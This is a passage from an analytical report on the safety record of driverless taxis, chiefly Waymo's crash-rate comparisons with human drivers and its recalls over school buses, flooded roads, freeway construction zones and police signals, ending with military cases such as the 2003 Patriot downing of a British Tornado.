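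The formula counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A Waymo usually collides with somebody else's car, so the rate per driver is the fair comparison. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's rate with human crashes per mile makes its crash rate relative to human drivers look almost twice as high as it should.

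The fraction at the front corrects for unreported crashes. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the police figure by 0.68. That estimate is national, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities. The main result holds without the correction, with a benchmark of 2.56 and a reduction of 74%.

Waymo limits the comparison to surface streets because it has driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. It cannot adjust for the time of day because the official mileage figures are annual averages. It also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, because police databases do not count an untouched car as a crashed vehicle.

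| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's crash rate varies much less between cities than the human benchmark does. San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but about 59% of the avoided crashes, so the headline figure depends heavily on whether the city's benchmark of 6.71 is accurate.

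### The Insurance Institute's study

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. The researchers excluded automated cars' crashes that a human driver would not have reported, rather than estimating how many human crashes are missing from police records. They read the operators' accounts of incidents from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, only 22% met or might have met that standard. The researchers included the doubtful cases, which raises the automated cars' crash count.

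Driverless Waymos had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million miles, so the Waymo rate was 68% lower (interval 60% to 75%). For injury crashes, the Waymo rate was 0.28 and the human rate was 1.49, which is 81% lower for Waymo. There were no deaths, but human drivers would be expected to have only about one fatal crash over that distance, and would have a one-in-three chance of having none.

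Austin was the exception, with 3.60 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.48 for human drivers. The Waymo figure is based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles, which is too few to show whether Waymo crashed more or less often than human drivers there. Its true rate could have been anywhere from 87% below the human rate to almost four times as high. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, with the 84% reduction in injury crashes shown above.

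In San Francisco, the reduction was 35% for all crashes but 76% for injury crashes. Gaps in police records may explain some of the difference. Injury crashes make up 53% of the recorded human crashes there and 29% in Phoenix, which suggests that San Francisco's records miss many minor human crashes.

The study also allows a check on Waymo's benchmark. Dividing the IIHS injury rates for human drivers by 0.68 gives 1.96 for Phoenix and 2.54 for Los Angeles, very close to Waymo's figures. For San Francisco, it gives 1.87, while Waymo's figure is 6.71. Much of this gap may be genuine, because the IIHS figure covers a wider region that includes Oakland, while Waymo gives most weight to the streets where its cars drive. Teoh and colleagues also suspect an error in some of the official mileage for San Francisco. But if 1.87 were the right benchmark, Waymo's total would fall from 841 avoided crashes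 to about 443, and its overall reduction from 82% to 71%, so the size of the benefit is less certain than its existence.

The IIHS study is independent in method and funding, but it had to use Waymo's mileage figures and the operators' own accounts of crashes. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that the federal data system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". The researchers had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents, then judge accounts that companies had partly or wholly blacked out. They want NHTSA to mark the main record for each crash and to make every operator report its miles by month and location. Without such changes, each new safety estimate will take months of reading, and a decline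 in safety could go unnoticed in the meantime.

### Crash types and empty cars

Comparing the types of crashes doesn't require mileage data, so it can include every operator. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to classify operators' accounts of driverless crashes from 2021–2024, then compared them with a national sample of police-reported human crashes. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on which crashes Jang counted as reportable. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56.

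In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit it from behind. For human drivers as a group, the two numbers are equal. Jang found a similar ratio after leaving out Waymo, but from so few crashes that the true ratio could be anywhere from 0 to 45 per 100.

In Waymo's data to June 2026, rear-end collisions account for 88 of the 182 injury crashes, or 48%. At the human benchmark rate, there would have been 169 out of 1,023, or 17%, over the same distance. Rear-end collisions were 48% rarer per mile than the benchmark, but they make up a much larger share of the total because most other types of crash were rarer still. There were 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with an expected 404.

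Jang found that in sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction, the driverless car was stationary in 65% of cases, compared with 6% for human-driven cars. This could mean that driverless cars are good at stopping before an impact, or that they stop where other drivers don't expect it. The crash records don't distinguish between these explanations.

Both Jang and the IIHS team found that about half of the driverless cars in these crashes were empty. An empty car has nobody inside to hurt, which lowers the injury rate even if the driving is no safer. In Jang's sample, 28% of all driverless crashes caused an injury, compared with 44% of those where the car had passengers and 66% of crashes with human drivers. Empty cars thus explained about 42% of the gap between the driverless and human injury rates.

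If every Waymo car had passengers and the injury rate rose in the same proportion, it would be about 1.04 per million miles, still 72% below the benchmark. This is a rough adjustment, since cars with passengers may also drive on different roads at different times. Waymo points to better evidence from airbags, which deploy in its cars whether or not anyone is inside. The rate of crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle was also 82% lower.

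### Why a crash rate is not a rate of unexpected behaviour

In many of its crashes, the Waymo did nothing odd. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo was, or might have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes they counted. Second Thoughts' *Human Drivers Will Kill 11 People While You Read This* describes a review of 45 crashes. The Waymo seemed at least partly at fault in four of them. In three of these four, it had stopped on a narrow road and a human driver hit it while trying to squeeze past. In most of the 45, another vehicle had run into the back of the Waymo.

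These counts may be biased in Waymo's favour, because the company writes the accounts. Jang compared the language model's reading of such accounts with the recorded points of contact. In 26 crashes, the contact points showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven that way. Jang attributes this to the operators' framing. Human readers may be less influenced by that framing, but they work from the same text.

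The crash rate also leaves out unexpected behaviour that causes no collision. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymos that stopped at dark traffic signals could block a street for an hour without adding to the rate. A Waymo that illegally passes a stopped school bus doesn't add to it either, unless it hits someone. A fleet that blocked a street once every 100,000 miles would do so more than 2,700 times over 271.3 million miles, and its injury rate might not change.

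Some crashes left out of the comparison injure people. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an SUV that tried to drive around a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck in the next lane. The truck went through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet, and two people in it complained of back pain. Waymo reported the crash to the regulator, but its comparison with human drivers excludes freeways and crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo. The comparison is fair because the human data omit such cases too, but a car can help cause a crash without appearing in the statistics.

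Waymo argues that its effect on road safety should be measured by counting every collision, regardless of fault. Fault is a legal question, and counting only the crashes that were Waymo's fault would miss harm from cars that drive lawfully but confuse other road users. If a Waymo stops abruptly and another car hits it, the crash counts against Waymo. This is a good argument for using the count to measure harm. But the count doesn't measure how often the software behaves in ways its designers didn't expect, and Waymo doesn't publish that figure.

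### The average driver as a yardstick

The human benchmark is an average that includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers. Teoh and colleagues point out that a fleet can beat this average without being "safe", and that it is equally legitimate to compare the fleet with how well a person could drive. Waymo replies that its benchmark measures the effect of replacing today's drivers, and that nobody has mileage data for sober drivers alone. In simulations, however, Waymo compares its software with an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard.

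*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% rarer than for human drivers overall and 90% rarer than for people driving recent cars with modern safety features. Property damage claims were 88% and 86% rarer. These are liability claims made by other people, so they are a closer measure of what Waymo was responsible for than a count of all crashes. The comparison with recent cars removes only the advantage of better vehicles, because the people driving those cars may still be drunk or distracted.

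A comparison with professional drivers would be useful too, but Waymo says that no public data allow one across a wide range of crashes. A report by Impact NYC still concluded that Waymos have more crashes involving death or serious injury than New York's for-hire cars. Andrew Miller, who writes the newsletter Changing Lanes, rejects that conclusion. The conclusion is hard to reconcile with Waymo's figures, which show about one such crash per 90 million miles. Deaths alone occur about once per 100 million miles on American roads, so for the report to be right, New York's for-hire drivers would have to be extraordinarily safe, unless the report counted serious crashes differently.

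The safety engineer Philip Koopman objects to the statistical approach. In a reply to a reader, he calls Waymo's claims "overstated" and expects it to take years to learn how safe robotaxis are at scale. Until then, the public will compare them with human drivers one incident at a time. A robotaxi fails that comparison if it endangers schoolchildren where a careful driver would have stopped, however safe robotaxis are on average. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) makes a similar case, using the example of a robotaxi from the now-closed company Cruise that dragged a pedestrian 20 feet when a human driver would probably have stopped.

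The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that examples cannot settle the matter without data on how often they happen. Robotaxis sometimes do dangerous things that people would not, but people do dangerous things far more often. This reply is convincing about total harm, because two teams using different corrections found large reductions, and Waymo's result holds under the harsher assumptions about San Francisco and empty cars. Koopman's incident-by-incident approach is better suited to finding unexpected behaviour. A strange and dangerous manoeuvre deserves investigation even if it is rare, because every car in the fleet may repeat it.

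### Operators that publish no mileage

Koopman also warns that Waymo's results do not carry over to other companies, and the IIHS researchers agree. They found 41 driverless Cruise crashes that people might have reported to the police, compared with 64 for Waymo, but they could not calculate a rate for Cruise, so its cars might have been safer than Waymo's or much more dangerous. The same applies to Zoox, which had ten such crashes, with or without a human supervisor. According to IIHS, companies other than Waymo do not volunteer their driverless mileage, and no national rule requires them to.

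California is a partial exception, since it requires companies testing automated vehicles there to report their miles each year. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* mentions a 2024 study by Chen and Shladover that used San Francisco data to compare driverless Waymo and Cruise cars with Uber drivers. That comparison covers only one city and includes a company that no longer operates, so it is little help in judging newer fleets elsewhere.

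*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses California's mileage data to show how much incident counts can mislead when mileage is unknown. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents per month barely changed, while the number per million miles appeared to fall. That fall could be due to chance (p = 0.27), so it is weak evidence that the cars improved. The paper also compares incidents in a database built from media reports with the collisions that companies had to report to the state. The monthly figures were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.12). News coverage is therefore a poor substitute for the crash rates of other operators, which have not released the data needed to calculate them.

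## Recalls and investigations of driverless taxis

A driverless taxi may be recalled for behaviour that does not affect its operator's crash rate, such as passing a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. In the United States, a company that recalls a vehicle files a report with the road safety agency, NHTSA, describing the defect, the events that revealed it and the remedy, which for a driverless taxi is usually a software update. These reports and the files of NHTSA's own investigations are the best public record of unexpected behaviour that a company's tests did not catch. Most of the cases below concern Waymo, the leading American operator.

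### School buses in Austin and Atlanta

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm (a hinged stop sign) extended, and stay stopped until the lights are off and the arm is folded back. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street beside such a bus and stopped, then drove around it. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car turned left across the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and continued down its entire left side, past the stop arm. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week by then, so the agency thought similar incidents had very likely occurred. In a request to Waymo for information, NHTSA referred to "unexpected driving behaviors".

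Waymo said the car had approached from an angle where the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible (Insurance Journal, 2025). That may explain why the car set off, but it then passed the side of the bus where the stop arm was.

Cameras on Austin's school buses film passing vehicles. By 20 November, the school district had counted 19 Waymo violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*. In one, a Waymo moved off while a pupil who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). The district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an NHTSA email to Waymo, Topka (2025) asked whether the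 company had done so.

Waymo gave its account of the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have features that keep them from blocking "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path.

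The rule about keeping out of the way was older than the release and had not caused this behaviour before. The new prediction method may well have been better on average. The fault came from the interaction between the two, as in Perrow's theory of normal accidents. If Waymo's validation layer was already checking planned paths against traffic law in September 2025, it let through an illegal manoeuvre, and Waymo does not explain why in its report.

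Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October, while analysing a rise in school-bus violations. Between 5 and 17 November, the company updated all affected cars so that they no longer prioritised clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. On 1 December, Austin's count reached 20 and the district decided to publish its videos. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall the next day, and the company filed it on 10 December. The recall described the repair Waymo had finished in November. The company's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that the updates had made the cars better than human drivers "in this important area". Neither his statement nor the recall report gives figures for the comparison.

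### Violations after the fix

Education Week (2026) reported that Austin had counted 23 violations by late January 2026, including four in the nine weeks after 20 November. If three of those weeks were school holidays, the rate fell from about 1.5 to 0.7 violations per school week. The update seems to have reduced violations without ending them, but the numbers are small and Waymo may have changed how much it drove near schools.

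One likely reason is that the update dealt with only one cause. Waymo attributed 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. Austin alone had counted 19 violations by 20 November, so at least seven had another cause or one that Waymo had not traced.

A violation on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up pupils. It then sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A staff member in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

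The driving software had acted correctly until a remote assistant, meant to serve as a guardrail, overruled it. Waymo says its software can reject remote advice, but the software had requested help because of its own uncertainty, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. Waymo could make the check safer by requiring two assistants to approve moving off but only one to keep the car stopped. Cars would then wait longer, including behind buses that are merely parked.

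Five human drivers passed the same bus, so Waymo's claim to be better than human drivers is not absurd. Testing it would require counting the drivers who stopped as well as those who didn't.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006), an investigation into whether a recall's remedy worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo had finished its update. The Austin school district's published figures do not show this, with 19 violations by 20 November and only four more by late January. Either NHTSA knows of many later incidents that are not public, or it is counting only some of the earlier ones. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* adds that the agency also wants to know what caused the incidents after the update.

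Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The absence of citations is meaningful evidence of improvement, but it doesn't prove that there were no violations, because police can issue a citation only if somebody records the violation. At the winter rate of 0.7 a week, Austin alone would have recorded about 14 violations in the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November, and recording none would be almost impossible by chance. By the rule of three, the Austin rate is now probably below one violation every seven weeks, as long as the district is watching as closely as before and Waymo still drives there at school times.

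NHTSA and Waymo may both be right. The November 2025 update could have failed to stop the violations, and later changes could have succeeded.

### A car that detected a flood and drove in

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* places the incident in San Antonio. Waymo states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross but continued at a lower speed.

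The car had already detected the hazard, so better cameras or lidar would not have fixed this. Slowing down is a reasonable response to many uncertain objects, such as a plastic bag or a shallow puddle, but a slow car can still lose control in deep water. The software needed a point at which it would stop the car instead of slowing it further, and on faster roads it did not always have one.

On the day of the incident, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep its cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was likely. This first remedy did not change how the cars respond to a flooded road, so it works only if Waymo can predict where the water will be. In *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter dated 11 May, NHTSA told Waymo to amend its report because the company had not yet supplied a final remedy.

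That same month, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The restrictions had apparently not been enough to prevent this, although the recall covered only faster roads and some of the flooded streets may have been slower ones.

### Thirteen cars in freeway construction zones

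Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that a Waymo engineering director discussed at a press event how construction and police activity can differ on freeways. The company had therefore considered this type of hazard before it launched the service, but it had not foreseen how its cars would respond.

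NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's chronology of its cars entering closed ramps and lanes. On 11 April 2026, one car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into a planned construction zone, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had given the cars better information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked off a closed lane. These 13 cases are a minimum, because Waymo also mentions "other events".

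A passenger, Elliot Slade, described one such ride in May to CBS News. The car sped up as it went through the construction zone, with police in pursuit, and eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood.

Waymo gives two possible causes and says that either or both could apply. The cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or they may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Better perception would address the first cause, but a car that recognises the cones and drives between them to avoid another hazard needs different priorities.

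A simplified planner shows how wrong priorities could send a car into a coned-off lane. Suppose the software assigns a penalty of 5 to entering the lane and a penalty of 8 to staying near a lorry that is drifting towards the car. The car will enter the lane. Engineers could keep it out by raising the first penalty to 10, but that change could make the car behave worse in other situations. If a road crew left a few cones beside an open lane, for example, the car might brake hard in fast traffic to avoid them.

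Waymo does not disclose whether its cars' priorities came from training or from a rule that someone wrote, or how many of the 13 cars had each problem.

Waymo started installing new software on 16 June, and all its driverless cars had it by 29 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and made cars slow down if they might be in one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help. It resumed freeway driving from 25 June.

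### The California freeway ban

Waymo cars drove into closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November 2026, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The two incidents that most concerned the state happened on 5 and 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction zone on US 101. The next day, a Waymo in San Francisco tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. It drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way (Rivers, 2026).

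The Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, citing the recall documents, reports in *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* that Waymo changed its cars' operating conditions on 6 November to keep them away from closed lanes. On 9 November, three more cars entered a coned-off work area. Waymo tightened the limits again on 10 and 11 November.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned driverless Waymos from all of the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". The ban covers testing as well as passenger service, but Waymo can still test with a specialist behind the wheel. The DMV will lift the ban once Waymo shows that its corrections work. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that the company soon suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. None of the closed-lane incidents in October and November caused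 a collision or an injury.

Waymo had now tried better information about closures in April, new software in June and a narrower operating area in early November, and incidents followed each change. The June software may still have helped. There were 13 known incidents in the 37 days to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days to 9 November, but Waymo had widened its California service area in August, so its cars may have been covering many more freeway miles by the autumn. If so, the rate per mile would have fallen. Even then, cars were still driving among road workers about twice a week, which is not good enough for a regulator, whatever the mileage.

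On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall over closed freeway lanes. The company was still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

### An officer hidden by passing traffic

Waymo filed a separate recall on the same day over the hand signals police use to direct traffic. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* dates the crash that led to it to 8 May 2026. An officer signalled a Waymo to stop at an intersection, and it did. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from the car. When the traffic cleared, the intersection looked empty and the car moved off, although nobody had told it to go. It collided with a vehicle emerging from behind a large obstruction.

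A crash report from Austin, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), appears to describe the same event. It records a speed of 8 mph, property damage and no reported injuries.

The software recognised the signal correctly but stopped following it after the officer disappeared from view. A human driver would know that the officer was still standing there. Waymo began sending out a correction in mid-September and finished on 6 November, six months after the crash. Waymo knows of no other collision with this cause. Officers seldom direct traffic by hand, so a month without another reported collision of this kind is little evidence that the correction works.

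### Guardrails that caused trouble

The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 was a common-cause failure because it left many Waymo cars needing remote staff at the same time to confirm dark traffic signals. Cars stalled at the signals, and HeadTopics reports that they held up an emergency vehicle for 40 minutes. Waymo suspended its service, and people had to retrieve by hand at least 63 of the 829 cars operating in the affected area, or about 8%.

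Waymos disrupted San Francisco traffic again after the power cut, during the fireworks on 4 July 2026, according to CBS News, which does not give the cause. Since 2026, California's rules have allowed the authorities to close an area to driverless cars during an emergency. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* explains that cars already inside must leave. This would keep more cars from driving into a blackout, but a car that had stalled at a dark signal could not leave.

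The worst harm from a guardrail occurred in San Francisco in 2023, when a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian and then pulled over when it should have stayed still, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 automated vehicles after minor crashes* (2025) describes her injuries as serious. Pulling over after a crash is a safety measure because it gets the car out of traffic, but it is safe only if the software has correctly located the person the car hit.

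Neither stopping nor moving is safe for a car in every situation. Cars that stopped during the blackout blocked the street, while the Cruise car injured somebody further by moving after it had stopped. Engineers often treat stopping as the safe fallback when anything goes wrong, but choosing between stopping and moving requires the car to understand its surroundings, and that understanding may be what has just failed.

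A guardrail can also be too weak. In June 2025, a cyclist who had been badly hurt in San Francisco sued Waymo. According to Baron's report, she claims that a Waymo car pulled over in a no-stopping zone next to a bike lane and that a passenger opened a door into her path. The car had a "Safe Exit" system, which is meant to prevent such accidents.

### Causes, vehicle counts and repairs

Press reports give different vehicle counts for some of these recalls. For the school-bus recall, RTTNews' *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Effectiveness Of Waymo School Bus Recall* (2026) gives 2,895, but Waymo's report lists 3,067. The lower number comes from the query NHTSA opened eleven months later. Waymo may have retired some of the cars by then, but neither source explains its figure. For the two recalls of November 2026, The Machine Record repeats an early count of 3,871, the figure from the June recall. Rivers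 and Tiền Phong both use the November documents and give 4,488.

| Recall | Vehicles | What went wrong | Repair | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates and chains, May 2025 | 1,212 | Cars hit barriers at low speed | Software, by December 2024 | NHTSA closed its investigation |
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Clearing the way took priority over staying stopped | Software, by 17 November 2025 | More violations |
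| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | Cars slowed for deep water but did not stop | Limits on where and when cars drive | Cars entered flooded streets in two states |
| Freeway construction, June 2026 | 3,871 | Wrong priorities, missed construction zones or both | Software, by 29 June 2026 | More incursions from October |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars entered closed lanes and kept driving | None yet | Waymo left the freeways |
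| Police hand signals, November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars dropped an order to stop when the officer was hidden | Software, by 6 November 2026 | Too early to judge |

The number of vehicles in a recall mostly reflects the size of the fleet. In the reports on school buses, floods and construction zones, Waymo said that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect, because all of them ran the same driving system. The Santa Monica Daily Press' *Waymo recalls 1,200 self-driving cars following minor collisions* reports that Waymo's first recall, in February 2024, covered 444 cars. The tenfold increase since then reflects the growth of Waymo's fleet. The shared software also makes repair fast. Waymo changed how some 3,000 cars behave around school buses in less than two weeks.

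Collisions with gates and chains are the clearest case of driverless taxis failing to deal with ordinary objects. Waymo acknowledged 16 such collisions between 2022 and the end of 2024. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 and said that several incidents involved clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid.

In other cases, the cars correctly stopped for the school bus and for the police officer, but then set off too soon. In both cases, they would have passed a test that ended when they stopped. To catch such faults, a tester has to keep the scenario running until the bus has left or the officer has waved the car on, and vary what happens in the meantime.

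Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises the NTSB's early findings on a collision in Santa Monica in January 2026. A pupil got out of the last of five cars queuing near a school and ran across the road between two of them. A Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. The speed limit was 25 mph, according to HeadTopics. NHTSA is investigating whether the car showed appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time. If the agency decides that it did not, the fault may lie in Waymo's specification, which the software could have met in full.

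These cases can all be explained without assuming that a car had a goal of its own. The school-bus violations are the clearest example, because the cars were following an instruction to keep out of the way of buses and broke the law in a way Waymo had not intended.

### Tesla, Zoox and Baidu

Most of this record concerns Waymo, partly because the company drives and publishes so much. The Las Vegas Review-Journal article mentions that other companies' automated cars have also had trouble with school buses, although only Waymo was under investigation for it. Without mileage figures from Tesla or Zoox, outsiders cannot tell whether a short list of recalls reflects better software or less driving.

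In May 2025, before Tesla had launched a robotaxi service, NHTSA was investigating four crashes involving the company's driving technology, one of which killed a pedestrian. The Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, started carrying passengers in Austin on 3 September 2026. The same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified that the vehicle meets federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The inquiry is about paperwork and equipment, not how the Cybercab drives.

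The Cybercab has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, which affects one guardrail, the ability of people at the scene to take control. A police officer could not drive the car away from an emergency the way the officer in Austin did with a Waymo, so it would depend more on its software and on Tesla's remote staff.

Baidu operates one of the world's largest robotaxi services, mainly in China. American recall files don't cover its cars there, so they cannot show whether those cars have had similar faults.

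### Why these files give no rate

Like medical recalls, these reports leave out exposure, meaning how often the cars were in a situation where the fault could occur. Mileage is a poor substitute. Waymo's 12 citations for the school-bus fault fell within about seven weeks. At two million miles a week, that is fewer than one per million miles, but nearly all of those miles were nowhere near a stopped school bus, so the rate doesn't show how often the cars failed when they encountered one.

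The cars' failure rate depends on how many stopped school buses they encountered, which Waymo has not published. The 19 violations would amount to about one in 500 encounters if Waymos in Austin had met 10,000 stopped buses by 20 November, but about one in 26 if they had met only 500. At the higher rate, many parents would probably want the cars off the road at school times.

The list of failures is also incomplete. Austin's cameras caught violations that would have gone unnoticed in a district without them, and a widely shared video probably leads people to report more of what they see. A car that behaves oddly on an empty street at night may leave no public record. Waymo's logs could supply much of what is missing, because its cars record what their sensors detect. The company could search the logs for every stopped school bus, closed lane and traffic officer its cars encountered, and publish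 the totals next to the failures. An outsider could check the school bus figures against the district's videos.

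## Accidents and test records of military systems

Outsiders can check part of Waymo's record because a school district films its cars, a regulator publishes its recalls and the company publishes its mileage. Little such information is available for military systems, so the public learns about their failures mainly from accident inquiries and from test results that somebody chose to release or leak.

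### Why there are almost no failure rates

Armed forces rarely publish how many aircraft their air-defence batteries track or misidentify, because either number could help an enemy. The Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about which weapons its autonomy policy covers, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

Inquiries usually start only after something has gone badly wrong, so they don't fill the gap. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports that Patriot batteries came close to shooting down friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War, but has no count of them. Inquiries also tend to look no further than the people on duty. Ding (2024) argues in *Machine Failing* that the serving officers who usually staff inquiries avoid implicating the senior officials who bought the system.

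Tests could supply more data than combat does, but they may be too easy. Ding describes sea trials of the US Navy's Aegis air-defence system in which crews could roughly predict the direction, timing and type of the next threat. A high score in such a trial is weak evidence of how Aegis would perform in a surprise attack.

### A Tornado classified as a missile

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British board of inquiry.

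The battery's main job was to protect ground troops from missiles, but it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. Its computer recognised these partly by their flight profile and partly by their failure to reply to the battery's identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. Friendly aircraft carry a transponder that replies with a code. The programmed criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and the Tornado's flight profile met them as it began its descent.

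A reply from the transponder would have prevented the mistake. Ground crew had tested it before the flight and the navigator had checked the switches, but the board found no firm evidence that it replied to any signal during the mission. Its power supply had probably failed without triggering a cockpit warning.

The Patriot's computer showed the Tornado to the crew as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The crew sent an encrypted IFF signal and got no reply. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery didn't have that code loaded. Its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado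 as its flight path changed.

The British summary does not give the battery's operating mode, but the crew decided to launch, which suggests semi-automatic mode with a human in the loop. The human check was weaker than it looked because the crew confirmed the aircraft's classification using the same missing IFF reply that the computer had used to make it. One failed transponder therefore defeated both checks, which makes this a common-cause failure.

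The American and British inquiries emphasised different causes. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command blamed the failed transponder and found no negligence by the crew, who had followed the rules of engagement. The British board listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the Patriot: its classification criteria, its rules of engagement, its firing doctrine and training, its IFF procedures and the battery's isolation.

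The software had applied its criteria as written. The Cove's *Lessons Learned*, an Australian Army article, concludes that automatic systems "will work within the parameters given to them". Ding quotes Scharre's finding that operational tests had already revealed the risk of Patriots misclassifying aircraft as anti-radiation missiles. Nobody had corrected the fault or covered it in operator training, so the crew was surprised by an error the Army should have expected.

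### An order to get ready that fired a missile

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. Hawley explains that they kept Patriot in automatic mode but had crews put the launchers on standby. The computer could still choose a target, but no missile would launch until someone switched a launcher to ready.

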